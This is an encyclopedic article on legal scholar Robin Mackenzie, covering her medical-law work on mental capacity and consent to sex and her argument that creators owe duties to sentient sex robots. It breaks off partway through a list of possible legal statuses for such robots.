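# Robin Mackenzie: medical law, mental capacity and duties to sentient robots

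## Career, posts and main publications

Robin Mackenzie is a legal scholar who was a professor at Kent Law School, University of Kent, in Canterbury, England. Most of her work is in medical law and ethics, and much of it concerns who is legally able to make decisions about their own treatment, sex life or death. From 2014 she also wrote about sex robots that can feel and are aware of themselves, which nobody has yet built. She argued that people who create such beings owe them protection from suffering.

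Her later papers rely on three terms. *Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has *moral standing* when its interests count for their own sake. *Decision-making capacity* is the legal ability to make a particular decision for oneself. In English law, a person can have capacity for one decision, such as what to eat, and lack it for another, such as whether to have an operation or to have sex.

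*Sexbots: Sex Slaves, Vulnerable Others or Perfect Partners?* (Mackenzie, 2018) defines sexbots as "sentient, self-aware, feeling artificial moral agents" that a manufacturer has customized as intimate partners for humans. Most writers on sex robots instead have in mind the animated dolls already on sale. A moral agent can answer for what it does, while a moral patient can be wronged or harmed, whether or not it is also an agent. Mackenzie's article in the journal *Robotics* later that year, *Sexbots: Customizing Them to Suit Us* (2018), drops agency from the definition but keeps sentience and self-awareness, so those two are the core of the idea. She contrasts sexbots with *carebots*, robots that look after old or ill people, which she takes to be machines without feelings. She concedes in *Robotics* that the whole discussion is "to an extent a thought experiment".

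### From compensation law to disability

The fullest record of her output is the Kent Academic Repository's list *Items where Author, Editor or other role is "Mackenzie, Robin"*, which has 94 entries from 1991 to 2018. It includes a doctoral thesis by Salahudin Hidayat Shariff on Malaysian child law, presumably because she supervised it, and lists one chapter on banking twice. It omits at least three of her papers: an article in the Italian philosophy journal *Iride* (2016), a commentary in *AJOB Neuroscience* (2018) and the *Robotics* article.

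Mackenzie's earliest listed publications come from New Zealand. In 1991 she and Evans co-wrote a piece on feminism in the teaching and practice of law. Two articles followed, one on *M v M*, a case about the legal sex of transsexual people and their right to marry, and one on compensation for victims of sexual abuse. New Zealand compensates injury through a state scheme rather than through lawsuits, and her 1993 article argued for bringing back a separate scheme for criminal injuries. These publications don't prove that she held a post in New Zealand, and Kent's pages don't mention one.

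By 1996 she had turned to writing about banks. Her chapter *Vulnerable Providers of Security* (1997) starts from *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, in which a wife had put up the family home as security for her husband's business debts. In such cases, courts must decide whether a signature counts as real consent, given the pressure the signer was under and what she had understood. In hindsight, the chapter looks like an early treatment of the subject that later dominated her work, though according to the repository she spent the next few years mostly on electronic funds transfer, corruption, internet domain names and databases. A 1999 chapter on who owns genetic information connected her work on intellectual property law with medicine.

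Hazel Biggs was her main co-author in this period. The repository has fourteen joint items from 1998 to 2006, ten of them pieces for *Progress in Reproduction* on topics such as donor eggs, reproductive tourism and the arrival of Viagra. In a longer chapter in 2000, they used Viagra to examine how health services ration treatment and define need. Their last joint paper, in 2006, was about untrained carers who take on responsibility for a dying person without knowing what criminal liability they risk. On her own, Mackenzie wrote about surrogacy, "wrongful birth" claims (in which parents sue because nobody warned them of a child's disability) and the regulation of reproductive genetics.

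Her work then turned mainly to disability. She wrote first about people who want to become disabled, including those who seek the amputation of a healthy limb. From 2009 to 2015 she published fourteen papers with John Watts, twelve of them in the *Tizard Learning Disability Review*. Several are guides to mental health and capacity law for people who have to apply it. Others are about autism, children's consent to treatment, or the case against extraditing Gary McKinnon, a British man accused of hacking, to the United States. One 2011 paper was about robots as assistive technology, three years before she wrote about robots with feelings.

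In 2009 Mackenzie and Mohamed Sakel reported on how satisfied adults with spasticity (a lasting stiffness of the muscles) were with botulinum toxin treatment, and in a second paper discussed how such surveys can help to run a service. These are among the few papers in which she handled patient data, as nearly everything else in the repository is legal or ethical argument.

### Posts, committees and the robot project

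The earliest dated account of Mackenzie's position is Kent Law School's *Professor Robin Mackenzie discusses link between disgust and the law in BBC Radio show* (August 2015). She was by then a professor teaching medical law and ethics, intellectual property and banking law, which matches the path of her publications. In December 2015 the school described her as Director of Medical Law and Ethics and convenor of the master's specialism in that field. The University of Kent's *We need to talk about sexbots* (July 2017) also mentions her undergraduate module on law and neuroscience.

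According to Kent Law School, she also sat on the ethics committee of the National Council for Palliative Care, the South East Research Ethics Committee, the research and development committee of the East Kent hospitals, and a group at NICE, the institute that writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England. NICE's *Autism in Children and Young People GDG Membership List* includes "Dr Robin Mackenzie", Director of Medical Law & Ethics at Kent, as one of the group's three service user and carer representatives.

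In August 2015 Kent listed Mackenzie as a member of the ethics and society working group of Robot Companions for Citizens, with special responsibility for law. Kent mentioned the membership again in 2017, and both times called the project an "EU funded FET Flagship Initiative". The project was only a candidate for flagship funding. FET stands for Future and Emerging Technologies, a European Commission programme that in 2010 opened a competition for very large ten-year research projects. As Prescott, Epton and colleagues explain in *Robot Companions For Citizens*, the project was one of six that received European funding for a pilot year from May 2011. The Commission was to choose two of them to run from 2013. It chose graphene research and the Human Brain Project, so the Robot Companions flagship never began. It is unclear why Kent still wrote of Mackenzie's membership in the present tense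 in 2017.

The pilot still matters to her career. Its premise was that Europe would have too few carers as its population aged. People aged 65 and over made up 17 per cent of the population in 2010, and Tony Prescott and colleagues used a forecast of 30 per cent by 2060. Forty-eight experts in the project's society group drew up a plan for robots that could help old people move, wash, dress and keep house. The plan's section on "Cognition and sentience" covers recognizing people, inferring what they want, learning from experience and keeping data safe, none of which requires a robot to feel anything. Mackenzie's robot papers start from that omission. Her *Robotics* article relies on work by Prescott and Paul Verschure, two leading members of the project, to argue that conscious robots are possible.

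In December 2015 she attended the International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington as one of 250 invited scientists, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists. The national science academies of the United States and China, the US Institute of Medicine and the Royal Society of London convened it to discuss CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and precise method of altering DNA. Kent Law School reports that she took part but does not credit her with a talk or a role in the organizers' closing statement. In her own comments, she stressed that the method would change animals and plants as well as people. She had already written about related subjects in papers on reproductive genetics in 2007 and synthetic biology in 2009.

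### Drugs, pleasure and dying

From 2006 onwards, Mackenzie also wrote about addiction alongside her work on medical law. She argued most directly against government policy in her articles on addiction, where she asked why public health and criminal law treat pleasure mainly as a risk. In 2010, in the journal *Neuroethics*, she proposed that governments fund the invention of non-addictive drugs as well as limit the harm of existing ones.

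She took the argument to a general audience in August 2015, when the British government was proposing to ban "legal highs", new drugs that existing law did not cover. *Blanket ban on legal highs marks a new low for liberty* (2015) attacked the Psychoactive Substances Bill first for its breadth. The bill defined a psychoactive substance as anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, which covers a great many things. Mackenzie's example was nitrous oxide, which people inhale for fun, but which dentists use as an anaesthetic and cooks use to whip cream. She also objected that the bill left alcohol and tobacco alone, despite evidence that they may do more harm than many illegal drugs. Both objections count against the claim that the bill restricted substances according to how harmful they are.

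Her deeper objection was based on "cognitive liberty", the right to control what goes on in one's own head, including which chemicals are in it. This right would protect a person who wants to take a drug, and also one who refuses a medical treatment, such as a vaccine that blocks the pleasure of illegal drugs. Mackenzie admitted that English courts had so far rejected such arguments. The usual reply is that exercising the right can harm others. She answered that people also suffer significant harm when the state stops them from choosing how to pursue happiness, but she did not say how much weight that harm should carry. Parliament passed the bill in 2016.

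The same interest led her to write about psychedelics, drugs such as LSD and psilocybin that alter perception and the sense of self. In a 2009 chapter, she considered their use in palliative care to give dying people more choices. She returned to the idea in two 2015 publications. In one of them, published in *Current Drug Abuse Reviews*, she examined what neuroscience could reveal about using psychedelics in health care throughout life as well as at its end.

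### Robots, and the record after 2018

Mackenzie's work on robots began in April 2014 with a talk at a London symposium on love and sex with robots. The abstract identified the main problem: the law permits sex with things and forbids it with animals, and a sentient machine fits neither rule. A workshop paper followed that November in Funchal, Portugal, and then an article in the French journal *Multitudes*, in whose abstract Mackenzie calls it ethically problematic to make feeling beings for work that humans would rather avoid. Kent's repository lists the 2014 talk as a 2015 article in the journal *Lovotics*, but Mackenzie cites it in *Robotics* as an unpublished manuscript.

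There is little evidence of her career after her two long articles of 2018. The latest dated evidence that she held a post is the Kent Law School address on her *Robotics* article, published on 11 November 2018. *Sexbots: Drawing on Tibetan Buddhism and the Tantric tradition*, in the *Journal of Future Robot Life*, dates from about 2020 and is probably hers, since its abstract defines a sexbot in nearly the same words as her *Robotics* article. Kent's news pages and repository do not give her degrees, the year she joined the university or her present status. NICE's use of "Dr" suggests that she has a doctorate, but does not show its subject or where she earned it.

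### Main publications

- 1992: *Transsexuals' Legal Sexual Status and Same Sex Marriage in New Zealand*, *Otago Law Review*. A study of *M v M*.
- 1997: *Vulnerable Providers of Security, Risk Management and Moral Hazard*, book chapter. On independent legal advice for people who guarantee another person's debts.
- 1999: *From Sanctity to Screening*, *Feminist Legal Studies*. On genetic disability and wrongful birth and wrongful life claims.
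- 2007: *Regulating Reprogenetics*, *Health Care Analysis*. On how to govern the genetics of reproduction.
- 2009: *Bestia Sacer and Agamben's Anthropological Machine*, book chapter. On how law and medicine sort humans from other animals.
- 2010: *The Neuroethics of Pleasure and Addiction in Public Health Strategies*, *Neuroethics*. The proposal for non-addictive drugs.
- 2010: *R v Brown*, in the collection *Feminist Judgments*. Her alternative judgment in the leading English case on consent to sadomasochistic sex.
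- 2011: *Including Emotionality in Tests of Competence*, with John Watts, *AJOB Neuroscience*. On the place of emotion in judging whether a patient can decide.
- 2012: *Challenges of Ethical and Legal Responsibilities When Technologies' Uses and Users Change*, with three co-authors, *Ethics and Information Technology*. On social networking sites and people with dementia.
- 2014: *Sexbots: Replacements for Sex Workers?*, workshop paper. An early statement of the robot argument.
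- 2015: *Capacity to Consent to Sex Reframed*, with John Watts, *International Journal of Law and Psychiatry*. On how courts should test the ability to consent to sex.
- 2015: *What Can Neuroscience Tell Us About the Potential of Psychedelics in Healthcare?*, *Current Drug Abuse Reviews*. On psychedelics in living and dying well.
- 2018: *Sexbots: Sex Slaves, Vulnerable Others or Perfect Partners?*, *International Journal of Technoethics*. On the ways humans and sexbots could harm each other.
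- 2018: *Re-theorizing "Potential" to Assess Nonhumans' Moral Significance*, *AJOB Neuroscience*. A short commentary on duties to created sentient beings.
- 2018: *Sexbots: Customizing Them to Suit Us*, *Robotics*. On the limits that ethics and law should set to a buyer's choices.

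## Mental capacity, consent and who is treated as a person

English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and Family Law, a legal publisher, explains that an unwise decision can still be valid. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities. They must show that the person cannot make a particular decision at the time it arises, and that the cause is a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A person's diagnosis, age or appearance alone does not prove this.

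Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person can make a decision only if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision by speech, signing or any other means. Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Someone who can follow an explanation in simple words or pictures counts as understanding the information, and retaining it for a short time can be enough. In the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the government calls this a "functional" test because it looks at how a person decides. If a person fails the test, someone else usually decides in their best interests, after considering their wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

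In a 2011 article in *AJOB Neuroscience*, Mackenzie and John Watts argued that tests of this kind typically measure only cognitive abilities, although emotion also plays a part in decisions and may affect how far a patient who accepts or refuses treatment is exercising free will. For example, a patient might be able to recite the risks of refusing an operation but feel nothing about the prospect of dying, and a test of memory and reasoning would not reveal the problem. The words "use or weigh" in the English test leave some room for emotion, since a terrified person may understand the facts and still be unable to weigh them, but section 3 does not require assessors to consider a patient's emotions.

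The same article took up neurodiversity, the idea that conditions such as autism are alternative ways of being that need no cure. This idea makes the proposal harder to carry out. If assessors measure patients against a typical emotional life, they will probably find more autistic people incompetent and take decisions away from them, which is the opposite of what neurodiversity activists want. If assessors ignore emotion, they may let someone refuse life-saving treatment because of an illness that has changed what the person cares about. Mackenzie and Watts focused on decisions at the end of life and acknowledged uncertainty about who may claim to be neurodiverse. Their case that emotion matters is stronger than the case that clinicians can measure it fairly. Philosophers are still debating how to treat emotion, and Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making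 Capacity*, starts from psychiatric disorders that involve a patient's affective states.

### Consent to sex

Nobody can consent to sex on another person's behalf, which is an exception to the rule that others may decide in a person's best interests. A finding of incapacity therefore amounts to a ban on sex, so judges have a strong reason to set a low threshold for capacity.

They did so in *IM v LM*, which the Court of Appeal decided in January 2014. 39 Essex Chambers' *IM v LM & Others* (2014), a commentary by barristers, describes LM as a 41-year-old mother of three whose memory had suffered after a brain injury. A psychiatrist thought she lacked capacity because she could not weigh the risks of pregnancy and infection. The trial judge disagreed, finding that she understood the basics of sex, contraception and disease. She had little grasp of what a pregnancy would mean for her, but he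 saw that as a reason to give her help and advice.

The Court of Appeal upheld his decision. It ruled that the Court of Protection, which hears capacity cases, should assess a person's ability to consent to sex in general, because assessing it afresh for every possible partner would be unworkable. It also ruled that the person needs only a limited ability to weigh information because, in The Law Society's summary, people with full capacity decide about sex in a way that is "largely visceral rather than cerebral". The judges therefore set a less demanding test because emotion drives the decision, whereas Mackenzie and Watts had seen the role of emotion in medical decisions as a reason to examine it.

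39 Essex Chambers pointed out that the law could, oddly, set a higher bar for a trip to the cinema than for sex, because courts assess whether someone can decide to have contact with a particular person.

Something close to this happened to TZ. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Getting it right in the balance between autonomy and protection*, he was a 24-year-old man with mild learning disabilities, atypical autism and hyperactivity disorder, and in July 2013 a judge declared that he could consent to sex. He wanted to meet other men, and Mental Health Law Online's *A Local Authority v TZ (No 2)* (2014) records that all the professionals who supported him agreed he should have the chance. The second hearing was about whether he could tell if a particular man was safe, and whether he could decide what support he needed. According to the legal blog Suesspicious Minds, the outcome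 was that TZ could consent to sex but had no real understanding of how to judge whether a partner would treat him well or violently. The court tried to design a regime of support around him that, in the blog's view, no real person could live with.

Mackenzie and Watts (2015), in *Capacity to consent to sex reframed*, argued from these two cases that the test needed to change. They considered the threshold very low, and wanted the law to look at sexual decisions from a "relationship-centred perspective", using an evidence-based model of how people make these decisions. Their proposal would replace the generalization in *IM* about how ordinary people decide to have sex with an account based on research.

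They also proposed training. In *Sexual health, neurodiversity and capacity to consent to sex* (2013), Mackenzie and Watts had already called for sex and relationships education for autistic and other neurodiverse people, which professionals would develop together with these people and their families. The aim was "socio-sexual competence", roughly the knowledge and social skill that a sexual relationship requires. In 2015 they argued that such training was essential if the law was to respect people's sexual rights and protect them from abuse and disease.

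This proposal depends heavily on training, because a more demanding test alone would leave more disabled people with no lawful sex life. The reform helps them only if enough of them can learn to pass the test. *Capabilities, capacity and consent*, a study that used observation of Court of Protection hearings, also argued for supporting adults who do not yet fully understand sexual intimacy.

The UK Supreme Court changed the test in November 2021 in *A Local Authority v JB*. The case concerned an autistic man of 38, with brain damage from severe epilepsy, who very much wanted a girlfriend. JB understood the mechanics of sex, pregnancy, contraception and infection. But he thought a woman consented if she didn't complain, and that once she had said yes she could not change her mind partway through. According to staff and medical records, he also touched women inappropriately and sought out vulnerable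 ones.

In 2019 the Court of Protection held that JB did not have to understand that a partner must consent, so he had capacity. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2020. Because JB wanted to initiate sex, the judges asked whether he could decide to "engage in" it, rather than whether he could "consent to" it, as earlier courts had. Someone deciding to engage in sex has to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout. The Supreme Court agreed. 39 Essex Chambers (2023) explains that the relevant foreseeable consequences now include harm to other people as well as to the person being assessed.

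According to the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Capacity and sexual relationships* (2024), some welcomed the ruling as a protection for women and girls, while others saw it as a restriction on disabled people's sexual expression. In another judgment from 2021, held by the National Archives, both sides reluctantly agreed that a person known as HD lacked capacity, because HD did not understand that a partner needs to consent. The Court of Protection was still hearing such disputes in March 2026, as in *Lancashire County Council v BC & Anor* (2026).

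*JB* moved the law partway towards what Mackenzie and Watts wanted, since the test now covers both people in the encounter. The test is also hardest on some of the people they were writing about. JB told a psychologist that he couldn't tell what women were feeling and that people needed "to be more obvious". She thought an autistic person could learn concrete rules, such as not hugging strangers, but that subtle sexual signals were very difficult to teach and the person had to want to learn. Her opinion of one man does not show whether training works in general. Finding that out would require the studies that Mackenzie and Watts called for in 2013.

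### Choosing a patient's future personality

A capacity test assumes that the decision belongs to one person with a settled identity. Deep brain stimulation can put that assumption in doubt. In this treatment, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to chosen parts of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Mackenzie (2011), in *Must family/carers look after strangers?*, considered patients whose symptoms improve but who also seem to become someone else.

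She started with the effects on families. Carers have worse health and more stress when a patient's personality changes, and they cope better when the patient's thinking declines but affection survives. After a brain injury or in dementia, clinicians can help by putting together a story that connects the patient's past with the present. Mackenzie feared that stimulation would break this continuity. The family might end up living with a healthy stranger who had claims on their time, love and money, and might feel guilty for missing the sick person they knew.

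Clinicians can turn the stimulation up, down or off, and Mackenzie thought they might one day use it to produce a chosen personality. She argued that they should use the clinically best setting, but that if several are equally good, the patient should choose, because a clinician's duty of care is to the patient alone. Relatives may want a say, particularly when the change in personality could end a marriage or lead the patient to spend the family's savings, but their wishes do not override the patient's choice.

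The device can change the person who chooses, so a patient might be cautious at one setting and reckless at another. Mackenzie did not think the untreated self was more authentic, since the illness had already altered how the patient thought and felt. Her position is reasonable, but it removes the most obvious way to decide which self's choice should count, and she left that question open. An instruction written before surgery would not settle the question, because a competent patient whose values had changed could revoke it.

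Mackenzie proposed procedures rather than directly answering the question in her title. Before a patient agrees to treatment, clinicians should discuss the risk of relationships breaking down, and they might include carers in the discussion or suggest that they get legal advice about family assets. Clinicians should also watch for relatives who press the patient to refuse treatment or to choose a device setting that suits the relatives, and may need to restrict who can adjust the device. She noted that health services save money by relying on family carers, who lack the pay, training and legal protection of clinicians. This makes a strict duty to keep caring hard to defend, though she did not say that carers may leave.

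Her talk of strangers is open to dispute. *I Am Who I Am* (2013) accepts that stimulation can profoundly change mood and behaviour, but denies that calling this a threat to personal identity is helpful. It holds that identity is itself a changing story that people form in relation to others. Mackenzie can partly avoid the objection because she mainly describes how the patient seems to the family, and a husband can feel like a stranger without having become a different person. But if stories help families after a stroke, they might also help after stimulation.

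The little evidence on this is mixed. *He's back so I'm not alone* reports interviews with eleven patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers, before the operation and nine months after it. The interviewees described personality changes for the better as well as for the worse, and not all of them attributed the changes to the stimulation. Eleven pairs are too few to show how often a patient comes to seem like a stranger, but Mackenzie's paper gives no figures for this.

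She continued to write about the subject until 2016. The Kent Academic Repository lists a 2013 paper on how patients with Parkinson's disease experience living with the device, a 2014 commentary on authenticity and autonomy in choosing a "New Me", and a 2016 commentary on stimulation for psychopaths.

### Who gets left out

Mackenzie's two papers on animals, a 2009 chapter and a 2011 article for activists, deal with beings that have little or no legal protection. In her 2018 article in the *International Journal of Technoethics*, she summarized the model from these papers and applied it to robots. She cited both papers there but none of her work on capacity or brain stimulation.

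Mackenzie's model begins with the work of Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher who wrote about people whom a community places outside the law's protection. Agamben used the term "bare life" for living people whom others regard as less than fully human. Mackenzie's examples are exiles, refugees and people in a coma. Agamben called the process of deciding who counts as human the "anthropological machine". Mackenzie concluded that belonging to the human species does not guarantee inclusion in the community, and that nonhumans might therefore be included.

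The second conclusion does not follow from the first. The exclusion of some humans shows that being human is not enough for inclusion, but it might still be necessary. Her better evidence is that the law already recognises companies, certain animals and a few rivers and trees as persons to some extent. She also counted people without decision-making capacity among the humans who lack full legal personhood, which is misleading for England. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity for a particular matter and remains a legal person.

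To explain why people exclude others, she turned to the psychology of dehumanization. She relied on reviews by Nick Haslam and colleagues, who distinguish two forms:

- People liken others to animals when they deny them intelligence, civility and refinement. In a milder version, they accept that outsiders feel fear and rage but not nostalgia or remorse.
- People liken others to machines when they deny them warmth, vitality and emotion.

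Mackenzie thought both begin with fast, automatic judgements. People need to know quickly whether a stranger is dangerous or diseased, so they react with trust or disgust before they have time to think. Slower reflection can then confirm or correct the reaction. She called the automatic reaction a "Darwinian button", meaning an inherited response that people are unaware of.

According to Mackenzie, the effect can be reversed. Verbal arguments can change what people consciously believe, while moving images and shared experiences work better on gut reactions. Considering the excluded being's point of view also helps people see it as having a mind. Whoever chooses terms such as "person" and "thing" can also do damage by shifting a being from one category to the other.

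Mackenzie supported this account with brain imaging. She wrote that the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in thinking about other minds, is active when people see someone as warm and competent. When they see someone as neither, the insula and amygdala respond, as they do to disgusting objects. She cited no individual imaging study in that passage, and referred readers to two reviews and her own earlier papers for details.

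Even if the findings are accurate, they do not fully support her conclusions. Each of these regions is active in many kinds of mental task, so activity in the amygdala does not by itself show that someone is dehumanizing a person. A scan of an adult also cannot show that a response is inherited, since people can learn prejudices. Where a process happens in the brain does not show what will change it, yet her advice about words and images relies on location. She reasoned that words change conscious views because stereotypes are located in the language areas of the prefrontal cortex, and that images are needed for the amygdala because it does not use language. To find out what works, researchers have to try the arguments and images on people and measure whether their attitudes and behaviour change.

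The two forms of dehumanization do not depend on the scans, and neither does most of the model. The link to Agamben is looser, because he was writing about law and political power. A state can deny a refugee protection through an ordinary statute, whatever the official who applies it feels. Changing people's gut reactions might build support for a better law, but it would not change the refugee's legal position until someone amended the statute.

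## The case that creators owe duties to sentient robots

Mackenzie gave her April 2014 talk at AISB-50, the fiftieth-anniversary convention of a British society for artificial intelligence research. She began with robots that could help old people stay at home after their bodies or minds start to fail. The best ones would offer company and touch as well as medical monitoring. Sexual satisfaction is also good for people's health, and it sells, so she thought it inevitable that the care and sex industries would merge. Their customers would include the many people who can't find a compatible human partner.

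The sex robots of 2014 were plainly things that an owner could buy, sell and throw away. Mackenzie expected sentience to disrupt this, because it would make the robots more desirable. If she was right, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to produce beings that can suffer. She took her warning about control from the writer Ken MacLeod, who had imagined robots whose exaggerated empathy for humans keeps them under human control. She thought a robot that enjoys pleasing people would be very easy to mistreat. It might spare the people who now do care work and sex work, but she found it "questionable" how far that justified creating it.

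The carebots in this talk were also sentient, unlike those in her 2018 articles. Removing sentience from the carebots narrowed her claim considerably, because caring for old people no longer required creating a being that can suffer, and the case then depended on the demand for love.

Her workshop paper of November 2014 added the idea of responsibility. As Mackenzie later summarized it, people who can create sentient beings for their own use must protect them from foreseeable harms, through a code of design practice and suitable laws. In negligence law, foreseeability helps to decide who owed a duty of care. A manufacturer who knows that some clients mistreat sex workers could foresee that sexbots would be abused too. In her 2015 *Multitudes* article, Mackenzie also argued that sexbots may attract stigma, which makes mistreatment more likely.

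*Sexbots: Avoiding Seduction, Danger and Exploitation* followed in *Iride* in 2016. Mackenzie later cited it in *Robotics*, along with her other early papers, for the claims that people will want companions who can feel and that these companions may need their own legal regime. In July 2017 she commented to the press on the Foundation for Responsible Robotics' report about sex robots. According to the University of Kent, she said that intimacy would require makers to build in some sentience and autonomy, and that this implied a capacity to accept or refuse sex, which the law would have to uphold. The alternative, she said, was to exploit beings made for the purpose, "however close to sexual slavery or bestiality this may be". That December she gave a conference paper in London on the limits of customization, later the subject of the *Robotics* article.

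### The argument in full

The two long articles of 2018 contain the whole argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intimacy needs feeling on both sides. People want a partner who loves them for themselves and was free not to.
2. A being that can love in this way can also suffer.
3. Its makers choose its traits, including how much it feels and how well it can stand up for itself.
4. Its makers therefore owe it more than they would owe a similar being that they merely came across.

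The first premise explains why anyone would build a sexbot. Mackenzie cited research that the quality of people's relationships, especially romantic ones, is the best predictor of their health and well-being. She also expected dolls without feelings to keep selling, partly because they are convenient. But a lonely buyer may only need to believe that the robot loves him, and she accepted that people readily attribute feelings to machines, so a convincing imitation could satisfy much of the demand. This would weaken her forecast, but the duty would still apply to any sentient robot that somebody built.

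Mackenzie supported the second premise by arguing that designers would have to make a sexbot's emotions humanlike, so mistreatment would hurt it as it hurts a person. She added that engineers may use something like pain to help robots learn, and that some customers may ask for a robot that can suffer. The premise is plausible for a mind modelled on ours, since someone who can love can usually be hurt by cruelty or loss, but it is less certain for artificial minds in general. If designers built a robot that felt affection but not distress, she would have to argue that the affection was not really love, or base the robot's interests on something other than suffering.

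The third premise is her most original contribution. Debates about the moral standing of animals usually concern which abilities count, such as feeling pain or reasoning. Mackenzie argued that the origin of those abilities matters as well. An animal's characteristics are inherent, whereas people would decide what characteristics a sexbot has, including how much pain it feels. The contrast is less sharp for domestic animals. Breeders have long selected dogs for looks and obedience, sometimes in ways that harmed their health. On her reasoning, breeders should owe those dogs something extra too, which she could accept without weakening her case.

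In *Robotics*, Mackenzie wrote that humans arguably owe moral reciprocity to all sentient beings, and that this duty is "surely" stronger towards beings they have created as companions. The 2014 point about foreseeable harm supports the stronger duty better than this brief argument does. A maker who fits a robot with a sensitivity to pain, weakens its ability to resist and then sells it to strangers has contributed to whatever they do to it. A passer-by who has contributed nothing must still not hurt the robot, but the maker also has to prevent the harm.

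Her commentary in *AJOB Neuroscience* (2018) connects the same duty with "potential". The word is best known from debates about embryos, where people disagree over whether a being has a claim now because of what it could become. In *Robotics*, Mackenzie cited the commentary to support the duty to minimize suffering. Potential could matter for robots because she thought consciousness might emerge from a robot's many processes without anyone designing it. If so, a maker who waits for proof of sentience will act too late. It is much harder to say how much anyone owes a machine that may never feel anything.

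Mackenzie meant her thought experiment to make people prepare for a possible future. The duty would begin only when a robot could suffer, however far off that is. Her calls for urgent regulation, though, depend on it happening soon, and in her 2017 comment she said that sentient sexbots would arrive "sooner than we think". She was also concerned about what happens to robots before they are sold. Animal welfare law protects animals in laboratories, and she pointed out that nothing similar protects a robot that might come to feel pain during research.

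### Jane, Zlatan and Stoner

The *International Journal of Technoethics* article opens with the story of Jane, who orders a sexbot from a website and calls him Zlatan. He can learn, show empathy and paint, and his makers have built him to be independent, feisty and devoted. Jane considers their relationship a loving one. Zlatan then decides that his life as an artist requires him to travel the world without her, and she lets him go because she loves him.

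Jane is lonely and orders another robot, Stoner. This time she asks for extreme empathy, so that he will do as she wishes and never leave. But she finds it hard to respect him and begins to bully him. Stoner puts her cruelty down to her suffering and bears it with compassion. Jane takes this for weakness and is tempted to see how far she can go in damaging and destroying him.

Mackenzie used the pair to distinguish moral agents from moral patients. Zlatan is an agent because he decides how to behave, and others could hold him responsible and perhaps punish him. He can also suffer, so he has a patient's claim to protection. She wrote that Stoner is "more like a moral patient", because Jane's order has curtailed his ability to decide. This description is a little too simple, since Stoner interprets Jane's motives and responds with compassion, which takes some moral understanding. But he cannot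 put his own interests first, even when someone is destroying him.

Extreme empathy is therefore a bad safety feature, because it protects humans by leaving the robot unable to protect itself from them. Between two people, the victim's anger or departure can limit abuse somewhat, but Jane has paid for Stoner to be unable to get angry or leave. His empathy even gives him a reason to excuse her. Mackenzie added that empathy is an unreliable basis for good conduct, since people who understand what others feel don't always act on it. Robots, without a mammal's evolutionary history or upbringing, might need a different foundation for their morality.

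Mackenzie's invented story describes a design that would leave a robot defenceless if its owner became cruel. Some owners will, so that is enough for her argument, though the story can't prove that submissive partners make their owners cruel. It also makes it harder to say who the creator is, because an engineer built Stoner's empathy, a company sold it and Jane specified it. Mackenzie usually assigned the duty to "humans as creators" without dividing it among them, but a customer who orders a trait surely shares responsibility for it.

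She read the story alongside the work of Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology who argued that when people use technology to protect themselves from some vulnerabilities, they create new ones. He wanted people to stop thinking of humans and robots as masters and slaves, and hoped that the two could develop together by accepting that each is vulnerable. Mackenzie shared this hope and added that people may also create vulnerabilities in the robots themselves. Stoner can suffer, for example, while a bomb disposal robot is vulnerable only in that it can break.

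Mackenzie saw that Coeckelbergh's model did not transfer easily to sexual relationships, in which both partners give and receive. He had in mind care robots that serve as tools between a human carer and patient. The vulnerability in her story is also unequal, since Jane risks a broken heart and the price of another robot, while Stoner risks being destroyed. Calling the vulnerability "mutual" is accurate but obscures the difference in power that makes a creator's duty necessary.

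### What a buyer may order

Mackenzie turned to Peter Asaro for the limits on customization. Asaro had argued in 2006 that robot ethics must cover the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and how people treat robots.

Mackenzie began with built-in ethics. Humans inherit some basis for kinship, empathy and fair play from their mammalian ancestors. A robot would not, so its designers would have to supply a substitute, perhaps by imitating the hormones involved in bonding and aggression. She mentioned an existing "Lovotics" robot with an artificial endocrine system, and research suggesting that human social behaviour depends on a balance between oxytocin and testosterone. But a robot that bonds with its buyer won't necessarily behave well. Mackenzie listed responding to others and fulfilling their needs among a sexbot's "ethical attributes", and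 Stoner has both in excess. She partly corrected this by requiring that a sexbot be able to put its buyer's wishes first without either of them losing self-respect.

Mackenzie also worried about the buyers. A sexbot that learns its partner's desires might uncover impulses that the partner would condemn and would rather not know about. Companies already design products to form habits, and a companion that is always attentive could be addictive. She did not settle whether this would count as a behavioural addiction.

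Mackenzie expected the law to forbid robots that find sex abhorrent, since they would experience every encounter as rape, and robots with a heightened sensitivity to pain they have not agreed to. She called making sentient beings for buyers to abuse "clearly unethical". She noted that other scholars condemn dolls that resemble children or simulate rape, because these may damage society and lead to similar crimes against people.

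She left a good deal open:

- **Reduced abilities.** Most people are far from perfect and might be happier with an imperfect partner. But Mackenzie called it "highly suspect" to create a whole class of sentient beings with a lower standing, and admitted that the border between customizing a robot and disadvantaging it is hard to police.
- **Built-in loyalty.** Jane's neighbour buys a robot, Helena, modelled on the wife of the footballer whom Zlatan resembles. Mackenzie asked whether makers should prevent the two robots from eloping, and how to weigh their unfulfilled longing against two broken human hearts.
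- **A wish to be hurt.** Makers could build a robot that wants torture or death, like the pig in the thought experiment that wants to be eaten. Minimizing suffering gives no clear answer if the robot enjoys the pain. A duty to protect its interests might, but only if its interests can differ from its wishes.
- **Resemblance to people who cannot consent.** Mackenzie asked whether sex with a robot would be abuse if it looked like a child but had the desire for sex and loved its purchaser, and she did not answer. Her own concern for society would support a ban whatever the robot's mind was like.

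### Thing, animal, person or something new

Many of these questions depend on a sexbot's legal status. Mackenzie considered four main possibilities:

- **Thing.** An owner could sell or destroy the robot, and its consent to sex would be legally irrelevant.
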